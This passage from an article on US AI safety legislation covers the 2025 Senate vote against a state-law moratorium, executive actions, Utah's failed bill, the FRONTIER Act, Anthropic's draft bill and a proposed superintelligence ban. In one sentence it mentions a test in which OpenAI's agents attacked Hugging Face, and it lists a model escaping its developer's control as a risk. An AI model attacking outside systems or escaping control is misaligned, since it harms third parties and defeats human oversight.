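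Some Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from making such rules. In 2025 they put the 10-year ban that Amodei opposed into a large budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This was the Senate's clearest vote yet on AI regulation, but it did not show that senators wanted federal rules. Senators who disagreed about AI safety could all object to a ban that also covered state laws on fraud and children.

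Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". None of these steps has the force of a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

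White House pressure still had an effect in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate. In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the party's primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

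### Bills awaiting the next Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It has the same 10^26 threshold as California's law and would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The commerce secretary could also suspend a developer's work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power would cover models used only inside a company, so it could have applied to OpenAI's agents during the test in which they attacked Hugging Face.

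The bill's sponsors disagree about whether it should override stricter state laws. The original bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency about risks, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but Obernolte had not agreed by the end of the month. Companies want one set of national rules, while Fiefia and other state legislators fear that Congress will replace their laws with a weaker one and then take years to update it.

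In September, some senators discussed a similar idea, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Two weeks later, Cruz, who was negotiating with Klobuchar, told Everett and Gold that the two parties did not yet agree on a bill.

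Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes mandatory tests, published safety plans and regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge.

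In 2023 Amodei wanted a model to pass its tests before release. Under his company's draft, a developer could release a model unless the government proved in court that it was dangerous. That would make it much harder for the government to block a release, and it is almost the reverse of Russell's rule that a company should have to show its system is safe. The draft is still much stronger than any federal law in force, because it would make the tests and outside reviews compulsory.

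At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency was in place to protect the public. It is the closest of the bills to what Bourgon asked for at the doomsday forum, although it would bind only the United States.

Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December, and in January he will again be majority leader, with another chance to act on what he heard. His spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained that Congress had made too little progress since the forums and proposed a special Senate committee on AI. Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", but hoped the two parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".
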